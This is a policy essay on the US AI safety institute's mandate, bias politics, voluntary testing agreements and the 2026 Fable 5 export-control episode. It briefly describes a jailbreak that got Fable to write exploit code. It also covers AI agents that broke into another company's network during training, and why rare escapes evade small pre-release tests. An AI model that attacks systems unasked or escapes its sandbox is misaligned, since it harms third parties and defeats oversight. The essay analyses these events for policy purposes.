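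| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Under study | State standards and a registry | None, since a state cannot give it duties |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, every year | The audit must be independent | None, for the same reason |
| White House accord | No | A committee of the company's board | None in the four promises |

### Secrets, skills and the checkers

Private evaluators cannot easily replace the government in evaluating weapons risks, because some of the correct answers are classified. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* argues that no company can match the federal government's classified intelligence, expertise in defending against weapons of mass destruction or secure computing facilities.

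One way around both the secrecy problem and the conflict of interest is to use federally funded research and development centers, private institutions that work mainly for the government. Another proposal from the Federation of American Scientists names centers at MITRE, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT, among others. These centers already work with the agencies running the June order's cyber tests. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal officials with clearances would still make the final decision. The evaluators would then depend on the government, however, which Cato's writers hoped to avoid.

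The shortage of skilled evaluators is harder to fix. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a proposed federal framework and warned that the framework's third-party audits relied on methods and a supply of certified assessors that did not yet exist. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, observes that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale. It suggests pairing an organization experienced in classified research, such as RAND, with a civil liberties group, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

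Making evaluators more independent would not make their tests more accurate. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that test results reveal little about how a model behaves outside the specific settings the testers used. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, said that moving from single models to systems of several agents adds sources of error. An accredited auditor could be honest and well paid and still reach the wrong conclusion, so someone needs to compare its findings with other tests and with what the model does after release.

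The Great American AI Act draft would have given much of that job to the institute. The Institute for Law & AI calls this an "expanded, quasi-regulatory role" and notes that the draft would have moved the institute out of NIST. The move would at least have kept the licensing of auditors away from a measurement agency that depends on companies' trust. However, developers would have chosen their own licensed verifiers, who would have been immune from lawsuits over the models they audited except for willful misconduct. Immunity would encourage new firms to enter a risky business, but it would also let verifiers do careless work without paying for the resulting harm. The institute's power to withdraw a license would then be the main protection against careless audits, and the institute would need enough skilled staff to recognize them.

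## Is the work ideological, and should it cover bias and rights?

The main proposals for testing AI differ on who should do it and with what powers, but they largely cover the same risks: help with weapons, cyberattacks and, less consistently, loss of human control. Civil rights organizations and research groups such as the AI Now Institute in New York and the Ada Lovelace Institute in London think this list leaves out most of the harm AI does today. They want public bodies to examine discrimination, surveillance and faulty public services as well.

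Many Republicans regard work on bias and rights as politics presented as science. Other critics have accused the US institute of serving a movement preoccupied with human extinction. Since 2025 a third group has argued that the Trump administration's campaign against "ideological bias" is itself ideological.

### The case for a wider mandate

Supporters of a wider mandate point to harms that have already happened. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams because face recognition software had wrongly matched him to a picture of a shoplifter. Between 2013 and 2015 Michigan's unemployment agency, using an automated system, wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. Neither system resembled a frontier model. Supporters argue that if the government measures the chance of a future catastrophe, it should measure harms like these at least as carefully.

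General-purpose models have related faults. Genevieve Smith, who founded a responsible AI program at the University of California, Berkeley, tested ChatGPT with colleagues on ten varieties of English. She reports in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (2025) that when users wrote in varieties other than standard American and British English, comprehension was 9 percent lower, and the answers were 25 percent worse for demeaning content and 19 percent worse for stereotyping. In another study, she and other colleagues found that image generators almost always exaggerated the imbalance in occupations where most workers are men. Women make up 43.9 percent of American financial analysts but appeared in only 16 percent of the images. Both studies predate today's models and are a poor guide to current performance, which is a reason to repeat the tests.

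Supporters also worry that people will infer too much from a narrow test. If a government institute examines a model for weapons and hacking risks, a state benefits office may assume that someone has checked it for other problems too. The American and British institutes tried to prevent this in 2024 by warning readers not to treat their results as proof of safety. NIST takes a similar precaution with its AI consortium. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the only public statement members may make about the consortium includes a notice that NIST does not evaluate commercial products there or endorse any. These warnings help careful readers, but a salesman can mention a government test without the warning.

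Surveillance is a poor subject for a measurement agency. A face recognition system that identified everyone correctly would be better at surveillance, so an accuracy test cannot show whether the police should use it. Legislatures and courts have to decide that.

Unequal performance is much easier to measure. Suppose a benefits chatbot answers 90 percent of questions correctly in standard English and 81 percent in another variety. With 400 questions in each, the standard error of the nine-point gap would be about 2.5 points, so even a small team could be confident that the gap was real. The institute already has a practical reason to run such tests, because it agreed in March 2026 to help federal agencies assess AI systems before adopting them. A system that understands some citizens worse than others has a performance fault, whatever one thinks of the politics. Smith likewise describes bias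 as both a product problem and a social concern.

There are good arguments against giving the institute responsibility for all of bias and rights. Much discrimination depends on how an organization uses a model. A lending tool and a hospital triage tool built on the same model can fail in different ways, and the agencies that oversee banks and hospitals can test the finished products. The institute is also small, and few other bodies can test whether an unreleased model would help someone build weapons. It would make more sense for the institute only to measure whether models work equally well for different groups of users, then give its method to the agencies that enforce the law. That would leave out much of what AI Now and civil rights groups want, but most of the rest would need regulators rather than testers.

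### Censorship and the 2024 committee debate

Conservatives made their objection most openly in July 2024, when the Senate Commerce Committee took up S. 4178, the earlier version of the Cantwell-Young bill to codify the institute. Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, had filed dozens of amendments, including one that would have replaced the entire bill, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024).

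At the session on 31 July, Cruz described a "radical AI Safety Institute" run by White House political officials and people from big technology companies, MeriTalk reported. He also attacked NIST's guidance on generative AI for listing misinformation, environmental damage and the amplification of "historical, societal and systemic biases" among the risks.

The worry behind this was reasonable, because someone has to decide what is true before anyone can call a statement misinformation. If a federal agency lists misinformation as a risk, a company that wants good relations with Washington may suppress lawful opinions without being ordered to. *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (Basu, 2024) quotes Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, who wrote that many Republicans saw AI safety as "a progressive cultural cause" or another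 attempt at censorship by big tech. He also thought a Republican administration would find it politically easier to do focused work on major AI risks. The institute's continued testing for cyber and weapons risks under Trump fits that prediction.

The Senate Commerce Committee divided along party lines over Biden's policies but not over the institute. Democrats blocked Cruz's amendment to rescind Biden's executive order by 14 votes to 12 (Communications Daily, *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO*, 2024). Cantwell complained that the order was not part of any bill before the committee. The committee approved the institute bill, S. 4178, by voice vote (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Four Republicans were among its sponsors (GovInfo, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, 2024).

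One of Cruz's successful amendments dealt with equity, and two outlets described it differently. MeriTalk wrote that the White House science office would have to tell agencies to keep certain ideas out of their AI policies, such as the inherent superiority of one race or sex or the claim that the United States is fundamentally racist. Transformer's *Senate Commerce Committee advances* quotes a broader passage that would have the president prohibit agency guidance saying AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way". The two accounts may describe different parts of one text. The ideas in MeriTalk's account have no place in technical guidance anyway, but the passage Transformer quotes could have stopped NIST from advising developers to check for unequal results. Congress never enacted the bill, so agencies did not have to work out what the amendment prohibited.

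Cruz's charges were partly right. The institute's first director had come from Biden's White House, and its head of AI safety had worked at OpenAI. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed the bill that week. But the list of risks he attacked came mainly from an older part of NIST, and the institute's first published tests did not measure misinformation or bias.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's complaint about censorship in June 2025 is harder to support. In the Commerce Department statement, he promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", but the institute had no power to impose standards. He did not identify a standard that had limited anyone, or any content that the institute had asked a company to remove.

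### Effective altruism, RAND and Paul Christiano

A different accusation concerned effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to find the best ways to help others. Many of its members, especially those called longtermists, give great weight to preventing AI from destroying humanity. Critics say this takes attention from present harms such as bias, so the accusation also appeals to some people who want a wider mandate.

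In December 2023, House Science Committee members from both parties wrote to NIST about research grants it was planning in connection with the new institute. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* quotes Politico's report that the lawmakers criticized NIST for a lack of transparency and for failing to announce a competition. They were mainly concerned about a possible grant to the RAND Corporation, a large think tank with ties to effective altruism and the AI industry. The criticisms, as reported, were about procedure, and NIST could have met them by holding an open competition, even if RAND had won.

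In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign because Commerce was expected to appoint Paul Christiano to a senior post at the institute. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. VentureBeat cited at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation", but did not identify them as NIST employees. One of them alleged that officials had rushed Christiano through the hiring process. Commerce Secretary Raimondo reportedly chose him herself.

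Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists considered Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work Biden had ordered on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and he thought the order's deadlines required quick hiring. But he understood the unease of scientists who were used to "methodical measurement research" and now had to help set up tests for "hypothetical risks from general purpose models".

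Raimondo went ahead with the appointment on 16 April 2024. The announcement, shared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Phib, 2024), also named Rob Reich and Mark Latonero to the leadership team. Reich is a political theorist at Stanford, and Latonero had worked on technology and human rights, so the team did not come from a single school of thought. According to the same announcement, Christiano had also started a program to test frontier models from outside the companies, which later became part of METR. This gave him directly relevant experience and a professional stake in this approach to safety.

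This is thin evidence of bias in staffing. It shows that one senior official had known ties to the movement, but the claims about a rushed process and threatened resignations rest on anonymous sources. Hiring someone with strong views is a problem only if the views distort the work, and the institute's later history is a partial test of whether they did. Lutnick kept the biology and hacking tests, which an administration with different politics could easily have dropped if effective altruists had been the only reason for them.

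The administration did drop one concern closely associated with the movement from the institute's written tasks, namely that a model might act against its operators' wishes. The institute returned to it in the incident practices of October 2026. By then the risk, which Kaushik could fairly call hypothetical in 2024, had become a practical problem for security agencies.

### The consortium agreement and the removal of fairness

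In March 2025 NIST sent members of its research consortium a revised agreement. According to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, the previous version had strongly encouraged them to contribute technical work on discriminatory behavior in AI models, particularly behavior related to gender, race, age and economic inequality. Smith, drawing on a Wired report, writes that the new instructions prioritized "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". NIST also removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members.

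Biometric Update describes a more drastic change, in which scientists had to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. If Smith's account is right, members could still study fairness, but NIST had stopped asking them to. Either way, research partners would have understood which subjects the agency now favored. Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that Trump's directive had begun to reach government scientists and their partners by April 2025. According to Biometric Update, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the administration's policy a "witch hunt in academia".

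Smith argues that calling fairness research ideological is "itself a political and ideological stance". Her case is strong where the administration replaced something measurable with something undefined. Testers can count how often a model misunderstands speakers of Indian English. Trump's order of January 2025 introduced the phrase "ideological bias" without defining it, so testers cannot count instances of it until someone does.

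Her title, which calls AI bias a matter of science rather than ideology, goes a little too far, because measuring a difference between groups does not settle what would be fair. Suppose that a model looks for fraud among two groups of 1,000 benefit claimants, with 100 fraudulent claims in the first group and 200 in the second. In both groups it catches 80 percent of the fraud and wrongly flags 10 percent of the honest claimants:

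| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Honest claims flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Share of flagged claimants who are honest | 53 percent | 33 percent |

The error rates are equal, yet an accusation is much more likely to be false in the first group. With an imperfect model, the agency could equalize the share of accusations that are false only by accepting unequal error rates. A tester can report both figures, but choosing between them is a political decision. Conservatives are right to object if NIST makes that choice on its own authority. NIST should still collect the figures, because the people who make the choice will need them.

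Trump's Action Plan extended the removals to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, where they also include misinformation. Companies may still test for anything they like, but many organizations use the framework as a checklist and could easily forget a subject it leaves out.

NIST has kept more of the old work than these instructions would suggest. When it renamed the consortium in May 2026, it cited Trump's January 2025 order and the Action Plan as reasons for the new direction. Yet one of the consortium's six task groups is still called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations. The group works with IARPA, the intelligence services' research agency, to study misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that intelligence analysts can use language models with confidence. NIST evidently still regards bias and misinformation as technical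 problems, at least when intelligence analysts are the users.

The consortium's stated goals have moved in the same direction. In 2023 one goal was to prioritize research into AI's effects on society. On its current page, NIST instead favors research that would "promote the development and use of AI".

Both presidents have openly used their orders to influence the choice of topics. Elected officials are entitled to set an agency's priorities, and they mislead the public only if they present a change of priorities as a scientific finding that the neglected harms do not exist.

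### Tests of political content

Two of the administration's policies require someone to grade a model's answers about politics. On 23 July 2025, the day the White House published the Action Plan, Trump signed an order against what he called "woke" AI. WBHM's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* reports that the order bars agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias, and that it defines such bias in terms of diversity, equity and inclusion, critical race theory and "transgenderism".

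All of these are targets of American conservatives. Trump said the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality", but an impartial test would have to look as carefully for a slant to the right as for one to the left. The order concerns purchasing, and the institute's main published evaluations do not include such a test. The institute has also agreed to help agencies assess AI before they adopt it. As announced, that agreement covers performance and security, but it could still lead an agency to ask for a test of political slant.

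The institute has tested for Chinese propaganda. Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek measured how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives, in line with Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. Democrats also wanted the institute to pay more attention to China. *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute's Role* (2025), from the House Select Committee on the CCP, records that the committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat jointly urged Lutnick on 23 May 2025 to expand the institute's role. They wrote of a need for "better understanding, predicting, and preparing for" China's progress in AI.

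Testing models for Chinese Communist Party narratives requires the kind of judgment that Cruz distrusted in 2024, because testers have to choose politically sensitive questions and decide which answers are misleading. The administration wants references to misinformation removed from NIST's guidance, but by requesting this test it has asked the institute to identify misinformation in Chinese models. Supporters can point to a real difference, since exposing a foreign government's propaganda does not pressure American companies to suppress Americans' opinions. A newspaper choosing a model to summarize news about Taiwan would also want to know the result.

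The test would be more convincing alongside a similar measurement of how often American models repeat the US government's preferred account of events, which the institute does not appear to have published. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell how much of DeepSeek's slant comes from state control and how much comes from the national bias that any model might pick up from its training data.

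There is less evidence of political bias in the rest of the institute's tests. The institute says it committed to its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance, and it published a cost comparison that did not help the administration's case against Chinese AI. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, overstated the 2025 results, but that does not mean the institute's staff measured them badly.

### What would settle the dispute

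The institute could answer much of the criticism by publishing its criteria for choosing tests before it applies them. It might rank possible subjects by the severity and likelihood of the harm, the number of people affected, whether another agency already tests for it, and how reliably a test could detect it. Help with making a biological weapon would score high on severity, and unequal treatment of benefit claimants on likelihood. Reasonable people would weight these factors differently, but critics could at least see the institute's weights. If fairness ranked high and the institute still left it out, the omission would clearly be political. If fairness ranked low because other agencies already test for it, civil rights groups could check that reason.

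H.R. 9363 would require the center to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers. Congress could also require it to publish its reasons for choosing particular risks, which would take little effort and reveal no secret test questions.

Having outsiders repeat the tests would do more to resolve doubts about them. To measure partisan bias, for example, a tester could write pairs of questions that differ only in which party or cause they mention, then have people of different political views grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. A consistent gap in grades between the two versions would be evidence of bias, whichever side it favored. To check its test for Chinese narratives, the institute could give its questions and grading rules to its British counterpart and to a university. If they classified nearly the same answers as misleading, the charge that American politics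 had shaped the grading would be much weaker. A few trusted laboratories could check any questions that had to stay private.

Disputes about staffing need different evidence. Open competitions for grants would have addressed the complaint that House members made in 2023. If the institute disclosed senior officials' financial interests and past affiliations, and set rules for when they must step aside, people could judge an appointment such as Christiano's without relying on anonymous accounts. A belief about the future of AI is not in itself a conflict of interest, and a rule that excluded everyone with strong views would exclude many of the people who know most about the subject.

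The consortium, with more than 280 member organizations, would be an obvious source of outside reviewers. NIST describes its work as "open and transparent", but members may not go beyond one approved statement when they speak publicly about the consortium, and NIST asks to clear their opinion articles before publication. The rule may be meant to stop companies from advertising their membership as an endorsement, but it also discourages members from saying publicly that they think politics has distorted the choice of topics. NIST could fix this by limiting the rule to marketing.

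## Do voluntary agreements give too little access, or too much control?

No law requires an American developer to show the institute an unreleased model, so the institute's choice of tests matters only if companies cooperate. Supporters of compulsory testing complain that this lets developers decide how much the testers see. Some limited-government writers argue instead that officials can hurt a company that refuses, so its consent is not entirely voluntary. Events in mid-2026 bear on both criticisms. In June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to restrict a launch, and a month later an OpenAI agent broke into another company's systems.

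### What the testers have seen

Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the institute in August 2024. NIST announced the next three, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, 21 months later, in May 2026. The table lists the main cases in which a developer or an institute has described government testing around a release.

| Model | Government testers | Time they had | Reported effect on the release |
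|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | American and British institutes | A "limited period" | None |
| o1, December 2024 | American and British institutes | Not announced | None |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | US institute | Not announced | OpenAI fixed security flaws |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | US government and British institute | Weeks | None before launch |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | US government | About a month of previews | OpenAI limited the launch to about 20 companies |

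This record is probably incomplete. NIST had counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but had published only a handful, and a developer that fixed a fault after a bad result would have no reason to announce it. Still, none of the developers in these cases reported holding back a model because of the institute's findings.

The time available is also a weaker guide to how thoroughly the government tested a model than it seems, because descriptions of the access can be vague. OpenAI wrote in its launch statement for GPT-5.6 that it had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" to the government, which could mean anything from a briefing to a full evaluation.

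The terms that NIST announced in 2024 provide for access to major new models but do not mention training data, training records, or models that a developer keeps for its own use. Even a tester with access may not get the right version, as when the institutes received an early version of o1 that had trouble using tools.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives some idea of what had been missing. The company promised the government "expanded early access" to its models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the evaluators, and computing power for the evaluators' research. The promise covers models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. Anthropic will decide which models qualify unless the government gets a say.

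The British institute has gained extensive access to models with companies' consent. It helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and it later ran OpenAI's Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Few testers could need more access than that to measure what a model can do. But the British institute has no more legal right to a model than the American one, so its record is little guide to what an unwilling company would allow.

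### How Fable 5 came off the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. Both are the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the British institute, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

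Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a narrower one. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon notified Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies had contacted senior officials by Friday morning, according to Axios reporting relayed by The Decoder.

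Accounts of the next day conflict. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says senior officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to fix the jailbreak or take the model down, according to a Reuters report in ARY News, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026). A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got a 90-minute deadline with no earlier warning that the government considered Fable's export a security threat. Both versions could be largely true if officials argued about the jailbreak for most of the day and brought up export controls only at the end.

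Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone that evening.

The danger seems to have been small. According to Anthropic, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried eight other models, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said defenders use the technique. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter on 14 June supporting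 Anthropic's position, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

Anthropic had an incentive to play down the finding, but a false claim would have been risky because anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. The evidence on the other side is weaker. A senior White House official said the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, a site known mainly for entertainment news. But confirming that a bypass works does not show that it gives an attacker anything new. Financial Express also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group of using the same method. It was unclear what they based this suspicion on, and Anthropic said they had never raised it with the company.

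The government also had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find it

Amazon's technique would apparently score low on the first two. It might score high on the last, because press reports described it within days. With a scale like this, Lutnick would still have had to decide, but both sides would have had something more definite to argue about than the word "jailbreak".

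### The legal power behind the letter

Lutnick used export control law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can privately notify a company, through what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that it needs a license to export a particular item. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American chip companies, to stop sales to specific Chinese customers who might be helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. But a license requirement covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

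The letter cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license for specific exports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the second provision concerns military intelligence uses by parties from specified countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick also applied it to Canadians and Britons, and did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

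A harder question is whether using a chatbot counts as an export at all. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable user sends a message and gets a reply, and never sees the model's weights or source code. BIS stated in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. Commerce could respond that access eventually gives the technology away, because a rival can train a copy on enough of the model's answers. The essay argues that this is unconvincing, because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

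Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government, calling its authority plausible and the facts unclear. The case for a license was strongest for employees who handle the model weights and weakest for ordinary customers, who made up nearly everyone the order affected.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which made an early ruling on these questions less likely.

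### The institute's part

Little in the public record suggests that the institute drove the decision. Anthropic's account of the pre-launch tests mentions the US government but doesn't name the institute. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of another part of Commerce and cited the institute.

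Kessler did not say that the institute had tested Fable before Lutnick sent the letter. The letter came only about a day after Jassy's call to Bessent, so any testing would have had to be very fast. Kessler said that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and that the law required no such review for a letter of this kind.

The institute had a clearer role in ending the ban. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reports that the institute's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the old safeguards, whose weakness had prompted the ban.

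On 26 June Lutnick allowed listed organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos again, according to Tech Policy Press. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In his letter, quoted by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models". Anthropic offered expanded access the same day. The government had no legal right to that access, but Anthropic made the offer while export controls were still keeping its best models off the market.

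### OpenAI's restricted launch

OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without any reported order. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Altman spoke with Lutnick on 24 June, and Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. A source told Axios that officials had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities, and that OpenAI had been working with them since before Anthropic's models went offline.

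OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June. It described them as partners whose participation it had "shared with the government", but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. Altman's complaint supports Axios' version. He said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

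Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its own restrictions voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. They were legally voluntary, but OpenAI agreed to them two weeks after officials had asked its main rival to withdraw a model, been refused, and shut the model down by other means. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer.

### How a voluntary scheme can bind

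A company can be legally free to refuse a government request but unable to afford to. Suppose a month of government review costs a developer $50 million in delayed sales, while an order like the one against Fable would cost it $500 million. Refusing makes financial sense only if it raises the chance of such an order by less than 10 percentage points. For a company about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was in June, such an order could cost far more, so a much smaller risk would make it comply.

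Kessler came close to confirming that officials use this pressure. A congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that the industry now understood that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any developer that bypassed the process in Trump's June order. The testing section of that order expressly authorizes no mandatory licensing. Kessler's remark suggests that licensing was unnecessary because the government could use export controls as the penalty. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, likewise argues that the controls on Anthropic turned voluntary review into required oversight.

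Other kinds of pressure work more slowly. If a federal agency makes a test a condition of buying a model, a developer that sells the same model to everyone has to submit it for testing or lose the government's business. Liability is another source of pressure. After an accident, the victims' lawyers will ask why the developer skipped a test that its rivals took, and a judge may treat common industry practice as evidence of reasonable care. Fear of stricter rules, a motive Araujo and colleagues suggested in 2024, works only while companies believe Congress might pass them.

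A company can read a contract or a court ruling and know roughly what it must do, but before Lutnick's letter it could not have known which jailbreak would lead to a ban. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, called the episode an example of "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*). After the controls ended, Lutnick posted that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), although no statute requires such approval.

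The criticism about control is therefore largely right about the government but weaker as a criticism of the institute's agreements. Anthropic had signed an agreement and let the government test Fable before launch, and Lutnick still restricted the model. The agreement neither gave him that power nor protected the company from it. The limits in H.R. 9363 on using shared information would not have protected Anthropic either, because officials learned about the jailbreak from Amazon.

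The secretary who oversees the institute's voluntary tests also controls export licenses. A developer that discovers a weakness in its own model might hesitate to tell the institute if the same department could use that information to ban the model. Increasing the government's control would then reduce the institute's access.

### Would testing have caught the agents that broke out?

The Fable dispute was about users who might misuse a model, but in the incidents later that summer the agents themselves did the damage. The attack on Hugging Face and the other developers' incidents happened during training or testing, so an evaluation in the last weeks before release would have come too late to prevent them. Anthropic's new commitments have the same gap, since they provide for government tests "before broad release".

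Earlier access would have helped only if the testers had measured how often an agent attacks a stranger's network without being asked. The institute's hacking and hijacking tests do not measure this.

That behavior may also be too rare for a small test to find. Suppose an agent does it once in every 1,000 long tasks. Testers who ran 100 tasks would have about a 10 percent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999^100). They would need about 3,000 tasks for a 95 percent chance. A developer that ran a million such tasks in training could expect about 1,000 attacks, so reviewing its own logs would be much more informative than an outside evaluation.

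Testers can improve their odds by building situations that tempt the agent, such as a simulated network with an unlocked route to the answers it needs. If the agent took that route in one run out of 20, testers would almost certainly see it at least once in 100 runs. The result would be a warning rather than a forecast, because real tasks are seldom so tempting, but it would still have been useful to OpenAI before July.

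Government testing carries some of the same danger. The institute runs agents in isolated environments, sometimes with reduced safeguards, and an agent that can escape a developer's test might also escape the institute's. More tests mean more chances of escape unless the institute's security improves to match.

The incidents are the strongest evidence for the criticism that the institute has too little access. It needs to see models while developers are still training them, and it needs the logs when something goes wrong. In the practices it issued in October, the institute invites developers to report incidents and near-misses, but a company can decline. Compulsory reporting would help more here than a compulsory test before release.

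### What evidence would decide

The institute could publish a register of its access to models without revealing any secrets. For each major release, the register would record when testers received the model, whether they had the final version, whether the developer had removed the safeguards, which requests the developer refused, and what it changed afterward. If testers usually had several weeks with a nearly final model and developers fixed the faults the testers found, a legal right to test before release would add little. Frequent refusals or late changes to the model would show that critics are right to say voluntary agreements give too little access.

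The best evidence on control would come from a developer that refuses to be tested at all. Anthropic's case does not provide it, because Anthropic accepted the tests and refused the recall. If such a developer released a model as capable as Fable and the government did not restrict it, the agreements would look voluntary in practice as well as in law. They would not look voluntary in practice if Commerce restricted that model but let cooperating companies keep selling equally capable ones.

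Some of the evidence already exists in government files. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, including Obernolte and Lieu, sent Lutnick 12 questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published. They asked who had evaluated the models, whether Commerce had held comparable models to the same standard, when officials first raised their concerns, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem before the order. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice procedure that the law sets for controls on emerging technology. The evaluation would be the most useful document to release, because it would show whether Fable had done anything the eight other models could not.

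## Who directs the institute, and can it publish freely?

The institute could not release an evaluation of Fable on its own authority. Its director answers to the director of NIST, who is also the under secretary of commerce for standards and technology. The under secretary answers to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president. The institute has no legal independence, although AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November 2026, calls it "an independent division" of Commerce. Congress has not given its director a fixed term, and any official above the director can overrule a decision to publish.

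### What protects a finding

NIST has its own experts review technical papers before it publishes them. That review catches mistakes in methods or calculations, but it does little to stop a superior from holding back a sound paper.

Until August 2026, Commerce also had a written rule against political interference. Its scientific integrity policy, which covers every agency in the department, including NIST, was updated days before Trump's second inauguration and committed Commerce to ensuring that findings "are not suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes". NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026) found that a revision dated 19 August had dropped this language without announcement.

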